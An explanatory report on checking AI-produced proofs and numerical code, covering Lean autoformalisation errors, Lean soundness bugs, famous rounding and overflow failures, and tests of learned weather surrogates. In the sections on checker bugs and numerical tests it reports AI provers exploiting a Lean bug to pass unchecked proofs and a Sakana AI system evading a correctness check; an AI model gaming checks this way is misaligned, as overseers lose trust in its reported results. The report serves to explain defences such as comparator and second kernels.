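The remark is elementary algebra as long as *n* exists. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, no such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. But Lean has a function that finds the smallest member of a set and returns 0 if the set is empty. An AI that uses this function gets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

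A translator could avoid this in every case only if it could tell whether *n* exists for any equation the author might choose. Bastounis and his co-authors prove that no program can always determine this when the equations have nine or more unknowns. Even a program that could solve the halting problem couldn't always do it. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in general. Bastounis and his co-authors then construct a series of ever harder questions of the same kind and conclude that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem", in a technical sense that they define.

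The proof rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is always right, so a company can't keep a promise to translate any text faithfully. The proof still allows a translator that sometimes stops and asks for help, as Bastounis and his co-authors recognise. A mathematician can't solve the general problem either, but the author of a real textbook normally proves that a number exists before using it. In Lean, one way to define the smallest number with a given property requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator that always used this method would have to stop at the passage above.

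None of the documented mistranslations arose because a question was undecidable. A reader can spot the missing conditions, the subtraction that stops at zero and the extra derivative. The argument from undecidability therefore doesn't help predict how often a translator will make mistakes on ordinary texts.

### Meta's 26 textbooks

Translating a whole book is harder than proving one theorem, because every definition has to be right and later results depend on earlier ones. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The translation had about 500,000 lines of code and 45,000 verified declarations, which include definitions and theorems.

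Members of the Lean community soon objected, in a forum discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Jack McCarthy examined one of the books, for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and reported that the part the AI had proved, about 60% of the book, appeared to be exactly what Lean's mathematical library Mathlib already contained. He called it "simply lying" to claim that the AI had formalised the textbook. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in this respect.

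Bastounis and his co-authors say these comments refuted Meta's claims, but don't include a reply from the company. The two detailed complaints concern particular books, so they don't establish how many of the 45,000 declarations are wrong. They do show that "verified" didn't reliably mean that a statement matched the book. Meta had checked for faithfulness, but mostly by asking other AIs, which may miss the same errors as the AI that did the translating.

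People could not easily have done the checking instead, because reviewing 45,000 declarations at five minutes each would take one person 3,750 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Skipping the review is risky in a shared library, because other people may build on a wrong definition without comparing it with the textbook.

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, warns that informal arguments written by an AI may be plausible but wrong, and that with formal ones "the difficulty lies in the translation between computer-encoded and human presentations of concepts".

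### When the checker is wrong

A proof assistant is sound if it never accepts a proof of something false. Lean has had bugs that made it unsound. Bugs that became known in July 2026 allowed it to accept a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved this, so an accepted disproof quickly attracts attention.

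The case of September 2026 is more awkward because it involved a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is true. (This was not Anthropic's formalisation of the theorem, which runs to 13 million lines.) People can spot a bug if it yields a conclusion they know is false, but if the conclusion is true, they can find the error only by examining the proof itself.

A single false theorem also invalidates every proof that relies on it. If Lean accepted 0 = 1, a prover could multiply both sides by any number and conclude that every number equals zero.

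Some bugs bypass the kernel. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command that searches for a suitable proof could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese AI prover, relied on this bug. Developers often train provers by rewarding every proof that Lean accepts, so exploiting a bug earns the same reward as finding a real proof. The researchers expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they mean that a checker reliable enough for careful mathematicians may not be reliable enough for an AI that makes millions of attempts.

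Bugs can also lie in parts of a program that no theorem covers. AI agents wrote most of lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Testing later found a bug in the unverified code that reads archive files and another in Lean's runtime, the conventional software that runs compiled Lean programs. Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, although the program can also receive other files from strangers.

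### How to defend against bugs in the checker

Lean's developers fix known bugs, but a fix protects only users who install the new version and recheck their old proofs with it. This is usually easy because the computer can recheck a proof without anyone rewriting it. If a proof fails after the update, someone has to find out whether it relied on the bug or a change to the library broke it.

A second kernel gives some protection against bugs that nobody has found yet. Programmers have written independent kernels to check Lean proofs, including Nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, and Lean4Lean, written in Lean itself. Both kernels would have to accept a false proof for the error to go unnoticed, which is unlikely if their bugs are unrelated. It is more likely if the second kernel's programmers copied code from Lean's own kernel or misunderstood the same rule as its developers.

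Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, guards against other tricks. It checks that the submitted proof is for the original statement, uses only permitted axioms, and avoids certain risky methods. One of those methods lets Lean run compiled code and trust the answer, so a compiler bug can lead Lean to accept a false theorem. Ammanamanchi and co-authors recommend such strict checks for both testing and training provers, but warn that Comparator doesn't close every loophole.

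None of this helps if the theorem is stated wrongly, so a person still has to read the statement. That is often manageable. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which nobody will read in full, but the theorem fits on one line: if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*. The Navier-Stokes statement takes more work to check because its meaning depends on the definitions of a smooth flow, a force and a solution. A reviewer has to trace each definition back to ones that other mathematicians have used for years.

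### A checklist for accepting a proof

A mathematician or engineer deciding whether to rely on a formal proof can work through these checks in order. The first three need someone who understands the subject, and a computer can do most of the fourth and fifth.

1. Write the theorem in plain language before looking at the Lean version, then compare the two condition by condition. Read every definition that the statement uses. If an AI wrote the statement, don't let only another AI approve it.
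2. Try awkward cases, such as an empty set, zero, a negative result or two points that coincide. Find at least one example that satisfies all the conditions, to make sure they don't contradict each other.
3. Remove an important condition and see whether the proof still works. If it does, or if a famous problem turns out to have a very short proof, look for a mistake in the statement.
4. Have Lean list the axioms. Reject the proof if the list includes a "sorry", and ask for an explanation of anything beyond the usual three.
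5. Recheck the proof with a current version of Lean, a second kernel and comparator, using a copy of the statement that the prover could not change. Record the versions, and repeat the check when someone reports a soundness bug.
6. Decide whether you need only the theorem or also the argument in the paper. If you plan to use a formula from the paper, find the matching Lean result and compare every term. If they differ, get an expert to check the paper's version.
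7. If the proof is about a program, list the parts that it doesn't cover, including any code that reads files from outside, and test those parts in the ordinary way.

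## Checking rounding, overflow and sensitivity in numerical code

A proof that a formula is correct usually treats its numbers as exact. A computer stores each one using a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, so it has to round most numbers to a nearby one it can store. The difference is called rounding error. Overflow occurs when a number is too large for its format. Either can make a program produce a wrong result even when its formula, inputs and units are right.

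### How computers store numbers

Most numerical code uses floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation: the computer stores binary significant digits and an exponent that gives the position of the point. Many simple decimals have no exact binary form. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011..., which recurs as a third does in decimal. A program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 in double precision, the usual format for scientific work, gets 0.30000000000000004.

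AI hardware often uses a shorter format called bfloat16 because it takes less memory and allows faster calculation. Its eight significant bits can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks the number whose last bit is 0, so the result is rounded to 256. If a bank's program counts approved loans in bfloat16 by adding 1 each time, the count stops at 256 with no error message.

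Longer formats have the same problem at larger numbers:

| Format | Significant bits | Adding 1 stops working at | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 24 | 16,777,216 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

*Recycled Error Bits* (2013) gives a 32-bit floating-point example in which 2,808,064 + 100.125 comes out as 2,808,164, because numbers of that size are 0.25 apart in this format. A bank that stored balances in dollars in this format could not record single cents in an account of $2.8 million.

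### Unstable methods and sensitive problems

The method causes the count to stall. If the program counts the 1,000 approvals in ten groups of 100 and then adds the subtotals, it gets exactly 1,000, even in bfloat16. A method is unstable if it magnifies rounding errors much more than the problem itself requires. The order of operations alone can make a method unstable. In double precision, −10³⁰ + (10³⁰ + 1) gives 0, as *Six textbook mistakes in computational physics* (2020) points out, while (−10³⁰ + 10³⁰) + 1 gives 1.

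Some problems are sensitive whatever the method. Take these two equations:

*x* + *y* = 2
*x* + 1.0001*y* = 2.0001

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.0001*y* = 0.0001, so *y* = 1 and *x* = 1. If the right side of the second equation is 2.0002 instead of 2.0001, *y* = 2 and *x* = 0. On a graph, the equations are two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves the crossing point a long way.

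The last number changed by 0.005%, but each unknown changed by 100%, about 20,000 times as much. The condition number is the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative error in its input. Here it is about 40,000 if the size of a pair of numbers is the larger of their absolute values. The magnification is greatest when the right-hand sides move in opposite directions. For example, changing them to 1.9999 and 2.0002 gives *y* = 3 and *x* = −1.0001.

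Multiplying the condition number by the relative rounding error gives a rough idea of how wrong the answer could be. In double precision the product is about 4 × 10⁻¹², which is harmless. In 32-bit arithmetic it is about 0.2%. In bfloat16 the equations no longer have a unique solution, because 1.0001 rounds to 1 and 2.0001 to 2, so both become *x* + *y* = 2. More precise arithmetic doesn't remove measurement error from the inputs, however. An engineer whose instruments are accurate to 0.01% can't learn *x* and *y* from these equations on any computer.

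### Small errors that add up

The Vancouver Stock Exchange started a new index at 1,000 in 1982. After 22 months it was 574.081 points below its correct value of 1,098.892. The exchange calculated the index to four decimal places and cut off the fourth after each change. In *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, the computer scientist Robert Floyd (1985) checked whether this could explain the shortfall, as a newspaper had reported. If all ten digits are equally likely, each cut loses 0.00045 points on average. The whole shortfall would then take about 1.28 million changes, or roughly 2,800 per trading day, which is consistent with the newspaper's figure of up to 3,000 a day.

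Rounding to the nearest value would have made some errors positive and others negative. If they were independent, 1.28 million of them would typically add up to about a third of a point. But the small bias from always rounding a final 5 upwards would have left the index about 64 points too high, which is why some programs round a final 5 to the nearest even digit. The Vancouver error came from a single operation repeated more than a million times. *Six textbook mistakes in computational physics* warns that rounding errors are typically correlated, and advises programmers to look for the one or two operations responsible.

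A similar error contributed to 28 deaths during the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the battery's conventional software.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which is exact. To get the time in seconds, the computer had to multiply by 0.1, and its 24-bit register held a value for 0.1 that was too small by about 0.000000095, according to *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024). After 100 hours the error was

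100 × 60 × 60 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

The computer used the time and the target's speed to predict where the radar should look next. GAO calculated how far the search area moved:

| Hours of operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost its target after about 20 hours. (The shifts imply a speed of 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

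A slow clock alone should have done little harm, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, and subtracting one time from the other nearly cancels the drift. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had improved the time conversion in only some parts of the software. The computer was therefore subtracting a drifted time from an accurate one.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the US Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had moved by 20% after eight hours. If the shift grew in proportion to running time, it would reach 50%, the point at which the system would lose a target, after 20 hours. Officials did not make that calculation. They assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the system, which took 60 to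 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

### How Balancer rounded in the wrong direction

Attackers deliberately made numerical errors worse at Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, whereas nobody was trying to do so in Vancouver or Dhahran. Balancer's customers trade against pools of tokens, and a program sets the price of every trade, so each trade involves an automated decision.

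When a customer requested an exact amount of one token, the Balancer pool calculated how much of another token she had to pay. The program first converted the requested amount to a common scale and rounded the result down. This understated what the customer was taking, so she paid slightly too little. Certora, a security firm that had worked for Balancer, explains in *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) that the program should have rounded up.

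Suppose the conversion factor is 1.1. A request for 9,000,001 units becomes 9,900,001.1, and dropping the 0.1 changes it by one part in 100 million. A request for 9 units becomes 9.9, which the program rounds down to 9, an error of 9%. Balancer's developers wrote in a code comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal", which was true for ordinary amounts. On 3 November 2025 attackers reduced the amounts in some pools until the rounding error was significant, then drained the money through repeated trades.

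Balancer's post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million, of which $45.7 million was protected or recovered, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. BlockSec's *Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at more than $125 million, including losses at projects that had copied Balancer's code.

The auditing firm Trail of Bits had reported the problem in October 2021, in another type of pool, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). It could not tell whether anyone could exploit the problem and marked its severity as undetermined. The firm also reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the library containing the calculation was outside the scope of that review.

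Certora had proved in 2022 that customers' shares in these pools never add up to more than the recorded total, and that a pool can't issue new shares without receiving assets. Both statements were true, but neither ruled out the theft, because neither limited what a customer could gain by trading back and forth. The proofs had also simplified the mathematical functions in which the rounding took place.

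### Numbers too large for their format

A 16-bit signed integer can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If a program tries to store 40,000, in some languages it stops with an error, while in others it keeps the lowest 16 bits and produces −25,536. Floating-point arithmetic usually produces infinity when a result is too large for the format.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after its main engine started. According to the extracts in SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, software in its guidance unit had tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. The software came from Ariane 4, on which the value always fitted, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value became too large.

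The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how an overflow shut down the rocket's guidance unit. The backup unit could not take over because it ran identical software and had failed a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the guidance unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The calculation that overflowed served no purpose after lift-off. The software was conventional and acted without human approval.

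Engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight data. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the failure.

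On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited a faulty overflow check to steal from Cetus, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Sui blockchain. BlockSec's *Cetus Incident* (2026) estimates that the attacker took about $223 million. Cetus said the faulty check came from an open-source library.

A customer who wants a share of a Cetus pool specifies the size of the share, and the program calculates how many tokens she must pay. In one step it multiplies a number by 2⁶⁴ by moving every bit 64 places to the left in a 256-bit register. The result fits only if the number is below 2¹⁹², so the program should reject anything larger. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) shows that the check used a limit of (2⁶⁴ − 1) × 2¹⁹², which is close to the largest number the register can hold. The program therefore accepted almost every number that was too large, and the multiplication dropped the leading bits.

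A decimal register with six digits works the same way. A number must be below 10,000 to be multiplied by 100 without overflow. If the check allows anything up to 990,000, then 10,003 passes. The product should be 1,000,300, but the register keeps only the last six digits, 000300, and the customer owes 300. By Dedaub's figures, the program should have required about 3 × 10²⁵ units of the token but required only one.

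The programming language did not stop this because it halts a program when an addition or multiplication overflows, but not when bits move off the end of a register. In early 2023, an auditor found a similar fault in a version for another blockchain, and the developers fixed it by adding a check. They introduced the wrong limit a few months later, when they adapted the code for Sui. *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), an audit dated 11 April 2025, six weeks before the theft, listed three informational findings and nothing more serious, though Dedaub suggests that the audit may not have covered the library.

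### AI-written code and faulty processors

The accounts of Balancer and Cetus don't attribute either fault to AI, and the faults date from 2021 and 2023, before coding agents were in common use. But the cases show that needing a very unusual input to trigger a fault offers little protection when people can profit by finding that input. The same is true of faults in code written by AI.

There is little direct evidence on how often AI-written code contains rounding or overflow faults. Coding benchmarks mostly run programs on ordinary inputs, and Cetus's code would have passed such tests. Tests of numerical code also have to allow small differences, because two correct programs that add numbers in different orders can get slightly different totals, and this tolerance can hide a fault. Tests can also have loopholes. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speed gains from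 a system that wrote code for AI chips, then acknowledged that the system had found a way to avoid the correctness check in some cases.

AI models also depend on low-precision arithmetic when they run. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that some of its servers had mixed bfloat16 and 32-bit calculations. Different parts of the program then ranked different words, or parts of words, as most likely to come next. The program sometimes dropped the most likely one, which could be the correct digit when a language model is doing arithmetic.

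Occasionally a processor returns a wrong result without any warning, a fault called silent data corruption. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program that used such results to work out file sizes calculated a size of zero for some files and didn't write them. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model attributes six of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training to silent data corruption. Six is a minimum, since Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

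### Checks for numerical code

The simplest check is to run the calculation again with more digits. *Numerical aspects of integration in semi-closed option pricing formulas* (2020) describes an option that a standard program priced at 4,115.317 in double precision. With 32 digits the price was 3,999.167, so rounding had added almost 3%. A large difference like this is a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right, because a deliberate step, such as the truncation of the Vancouver Stock Exchange index to three decimals, causes the same error at any precision. It is best to do the second run on a different machine, in case the first machine's processor is faulty.

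Calculating with more digits also doesn't show how uncertain inputs affect the answer. To check that, a programmer can change each input slightly and see how far the answer moves. In the lending formula from earlier, raising the applicant's share of committed income from 0.70 to 0.71, or 1.4%, raises her estimated default probability by 3.7%, about two and a half times as much. That formula is well behaved, but the same test on the two equations would move the answer from (1, 1) to (0, 2). A few trials can miss the worst combination of changes, particularly when there are many inputs. Simulations that feed each result into the next step, including those that use learned models, need this test too.

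Interval arithmetic covers all the combinations at once. The program carries a lower and an upper bound for each number and rounds them outwards, so the true answer must lie between them. If the last number in the equations is between 2.0000 and 2.0002, *x* and *y* can each be anything from 0 to 2. However, the bounds can become too wide to be useful. If *x* lies between 0 and 2, simple interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Rough bounds are still enough to find many overflows. The two numbers that Cetus multiplied could each have 128 bits, so their product could have 256, and shifting it left by 64 places could require 320.

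A conservation check tests whether a quantity stays the same, or moves in only one direction, as it should. Certora names two that would have caught Balancer's fault. One checks that swapping one token for another and back never leaves a customer with more than she started with, and the other checks that no operation reduces the value of a share in the pool. The Vancouver exchange could have recalculated its index from current share prices each evening and compared it with the running value. Such checks don't require knowing the correct answer, but they cover only the quantities somebody thought to include, as the 2022 proofs showed.

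Trail of Bits recommends fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual inputs and sequences of operations and checks that rules like these still hold. Its fuzzer had found similar rounding faults in Balancer's code in April 2021. A fuzzer can find a tiny error without showing that it matters, so someone has to work out what happens when amounts are very small or the operation repeats thousands of times.

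Random inputs may also miss a narrow range, so programmers should test both sides of every limit. In the six-digit example, the check must accept 9,999 and reject 10,000. Cetus's developers could have run the equivalent test with 2¹⁹² − 1 and 2¹⁹². Ariane 5's software needed testing on the new trajectory, and the Patriot's needed testing at long running times. A programmer could have tested the Patriot's clock conversion without waiting 100 hours by setting the counter to 3,600,000 and comparing the result with 360,000 seconds.

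## Testing learned models of physical systems

A simulation of a physical system is approximate even without rounding errors, because it calculates forces or temperatures at a limited number of points. To simulate a structure, engineers divide it into small blocks, called finite elements, and smaller blocks usually give a more accurate result. A model with blocks that were too large contributed to the loss of the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, in August 1991. The builders were lowering the base into the sea to test it when water rushed into one of its four legs. The base was worth 1.3 billion kroner ($194 million) and sank within minutes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991).

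The base had 24 hollow cells, and a wall failed at one of the triangular joints between them. Investigators found that the finite-element model had underestimated the shear forces there by 47%. (Shear pushes one part of a wall sideways past the next.) As a result, the wall had no stirrups at the joint, the steel loops that help concrete resist shear. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the joint could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the designers had continued the stirrups higher up the wall. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65. The builder confirmed the cause by testing full-scale sections, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

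Sleipner A involved no AI, so it is not evidence of how often learned models fail. But the engineers had ways of finding the error that are only partly available to users of learned models.

Sleipner's engineers could have checked their computer model by hand. Seawater at a depth of 65 metres has a pressure of about 650 kilopascals, so it pushes on one side of a strip of wall one metre high and four metres wide (an invented width) with 2,600 kilonewtons. If the strip is held at both ends, each end must carry half of that, or 1,300 kilonewtons, however complicated the stresses inside the concrete are. A computer model that gives 690 kilonewtons at each end must be wrong. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, has since turned the Sleipner joint into an exercise and lists hand calculation among the techniques to consider.

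They could also have refined the grid of blocks. Suppose a solver, a program that solves the physical equations numerically, gives a force of 960. Halving the size of the blocks gives 990, and halving it again gives 997.5. The changes are 30 and 7.5, so each halving seems to divide the error by four. If that continues, the remaining changes will add up to 7.5/3, or 2.5, and the exact solution is about 1,000. The engineer has estimated the error without knowing the right answer. But refinement doesn't reveal a wrong load or a wrong equation, because the solver will converge on the solution to whatever problem she gave it.

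### How a surrogate learns and why it is fast

A surrogate model, which is trained to replace a slow simulation, does not produce such a sequence of increasingly accurate answers. To train one, an engineer might run a conventional solver on 1,000 car shapes and record the air pressure on each. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average difference between its predictions and the recorded pressures. Developers train weather models in a similar way, mostly on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model.

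Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, examined why the surrogate is faster than the solver in three problems. For a car, the surrogate predicts the surface pressure directly, whereas the solver calculates the flow in all the surrounding air and corrects the result repeatedly until the equations balance. For a swirling fluid, the surrogate replaces many short time steps with a few long ones. For water seeping through the ground, the surrogate is faster because modern chips carry out its operations very efficiently, not because it does less arithmetic.

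Before using the surrogate, the engineer must run simulations and train it on the results. If each simulation takes 10 hours, running 1,000 of them and training for 200 hours takes 10,200 hours. Even if each prediction then takes no time, the surrogate saves computing time only after 1,020 new designs.

Mathematicians can often derive how a conventional solver's error shrinks as the grid gets finer. Huang and Stuart note that no comparably sharp estimates exist for neural operators, the type of surrogate they tested, and that more training data or a larger model brought diminishing improvements. Engineers therefore have to measure the error on test cases, and an average can obscure large errors in the cases that matter. If a surrogate is wrong by 0.5% on 9,990 ordinary cases and by 30% on 10 extreme ones, its average error is 0.53%. Training a surrogate to minimise average error has the same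 problem, because improving ten cases in 10,000 barely lowers the average.

### Comparisons with weak opponents

A surrogate's speedup is meaningful only if it is measured against a solver with the same error. Suppose a solver for a two-dimensional flow takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.01%, while a surrogate takes 0.1 seconds and has an error of 1%. The surrogate is 1,000 times as fast, but its error is 100 times as large. If halving the grid spacing divides the solver's error by four, the solver can reach an error of 1% with a spacing ten times as wide. It then needs a tenth as many points in each direction and a tenth as many time steps, which is a thousandth of the work, so it also takes 0.1 seconds.

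*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning outperformed a standard method for solving equations of fluid flow. Of these, 60 (79%) compared it with a weak baseline. The review also found evidence that researchers often left negative results unpublished, so the literature made learned models look better than they were.

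Later researchers responded with stricter tests. *Breakeven complexity* (2026), which cites the review as its motivation, proposes comparing methods on the computation they require as well as their accuracy. In *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025), a method built on a conventional solver had errors about a tenth as large as those of the Fourier neural operator, a widely used surrogate. The two methods' predictions looked alike on data similar to the training data, so a realistic picture of a flow is poor evidence that the prediction is accurate.

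Huang and Stuart's results are more favourable to surrogates. On all three problems, their surrogates were faster than a well-chosen solver at low to moderate accuracy but slower at high accuracy. They deliberately left training out of the comparison, which favours the surrogates. The speed of surrogates is therefore useful for some tasks, such as discarding bad car shapes early in a design, but much less useful for the final check of a part that must not break.

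### Errors that grow from step to step

Many surrogates predict only a short step ahead. To forecast further, a program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, along with its error. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.1%. If the errors merely add up, the total after 50 steps is 5%. If each step also magnifies the existing error by 10%, the total after *n* steps is

0.1% × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + ... + 1.1^(*n*−1)) = 0.1% × (1.1^*n* − 1)/0.1.

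| Steps | Errors only add | Each step also magnifies earlier errors by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 116% |

Ten steps would hardly distinguish the two cases. Better accuracy per step also helps less than one might hope. If the developers halve the new error at each step to 0.05%, the total passes 116% after 58 steps instead of 50. Tests therefore have to run for as many steps as the real forecast will. (Real errors don't follow the formula forever, since a wrong forecast eventually becomes no better than a guess.)

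Some of this error growth comes from the physical system. Two accurate weather simulations that start from slightly different temperatures will also drift apart. Running the trusted solver twice, with slightly different starting values, shows how much growth the physics produces. If the surrogate's errors grow much faster than that, the extra growth comes from the model.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that forecasts in six-hour steps, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. During training, the developers also scored chains of predictions up to three days long, which penalises errors that grow. The model produces an ensemble, a set of 50 or more forecasts from the same starting weather. If the forecasts diverge, forecasters know the outcome is uncertain, although all the forecasts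 can share the same mistake.

### Forecasting the strongest storms

Learned weather models have had unusually thorough tests because forecasters can compare every prediction with the actual weather a few days later. At ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, the learned model's errors in forecasts several days ahead are 5 to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). For tropical cyclones, Alet and colleagues report that the average storm position in their model's ensemble was 230 km off after five days, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. That gives forecasters about 30 hours more warning at the same accuracy.

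The US National Hurricane Center added the DeepMind model to some of its combined forecasts in 2026. Its operations chief says individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Specialists still decide how to blend the forecasts, so the DeepMind model's output is advisory.

A model's average accuracy over many storms doesn't show how it will handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the learned weather model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure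 at their centre, so this removed almost all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. To check whether any difference came from the smaller training set, they trained a third version with the same number of samples removed at random but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

All three versions were about equally accurate at forecasting global weather overall. The two trained on strong storms also forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they predicted slightly too little strength. The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast the Category 5 storms. When Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in a day in 2023, all its forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, and none brought the pressure below 980 hectopascals in five days, while the Category 5 threshold was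 970. It still forecast the storms' tracks about as well as the full model did, so testing only the tracks would not have revealed the problem.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model still forecast that some storms there would reach Category 5. It had apparently learned from storms in the other ocean. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics could not replace strong tropical storms in the training data, probably because different physical processes drive them. A model may therefore be able to forecast an event that is new to one place if it has trained on similar events elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* offers the same explanation for forecasts of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. The cyclone experiment used one older model, and the researchers only speculate that the result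 applies to others.

### The dispute over record heat

Newer evidence on extremes seemed to confirm the problem. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading learned models with HRES, ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast. They counted an event as a record if it was more extreme than anything from 1979 to 2017 at the same place in the same calendar month, which gave 162,751 heat records in 2020. The learned models mostly did better across all the weather tested, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record.

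Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. If there is a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 40°C, the single number with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 31°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore forecast about 31°C, and on the rare hot day it will be about 9 degrees too low even if it judged the chances perfectly. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it can forecast 40°C. Averaging physics-based forecasts has the same effect as training on squared error. For more than 80% of the heat records Wessel and colleagues examined, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble.

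They therefore compared learned ensembles with a physics-based ensemble, using temperatures from 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the length of the forecast, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The range was 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so much of the gap came from a bias that forecasters can remove. But the learned models still estimated the probability of a record better than the corrected ensemble did.

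The result depends partly on which temperatures are treated as true. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 local heat records, and only 317,268 appear in both. The learned models clearly did better than the physics-based ensemble when scored against the dataset on which their developers had fine-tuned them, but not consistently when scored against the other. They also did better when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. There, 50 to 52% of records were hotter than every learned forecast, while 62 to 63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble.

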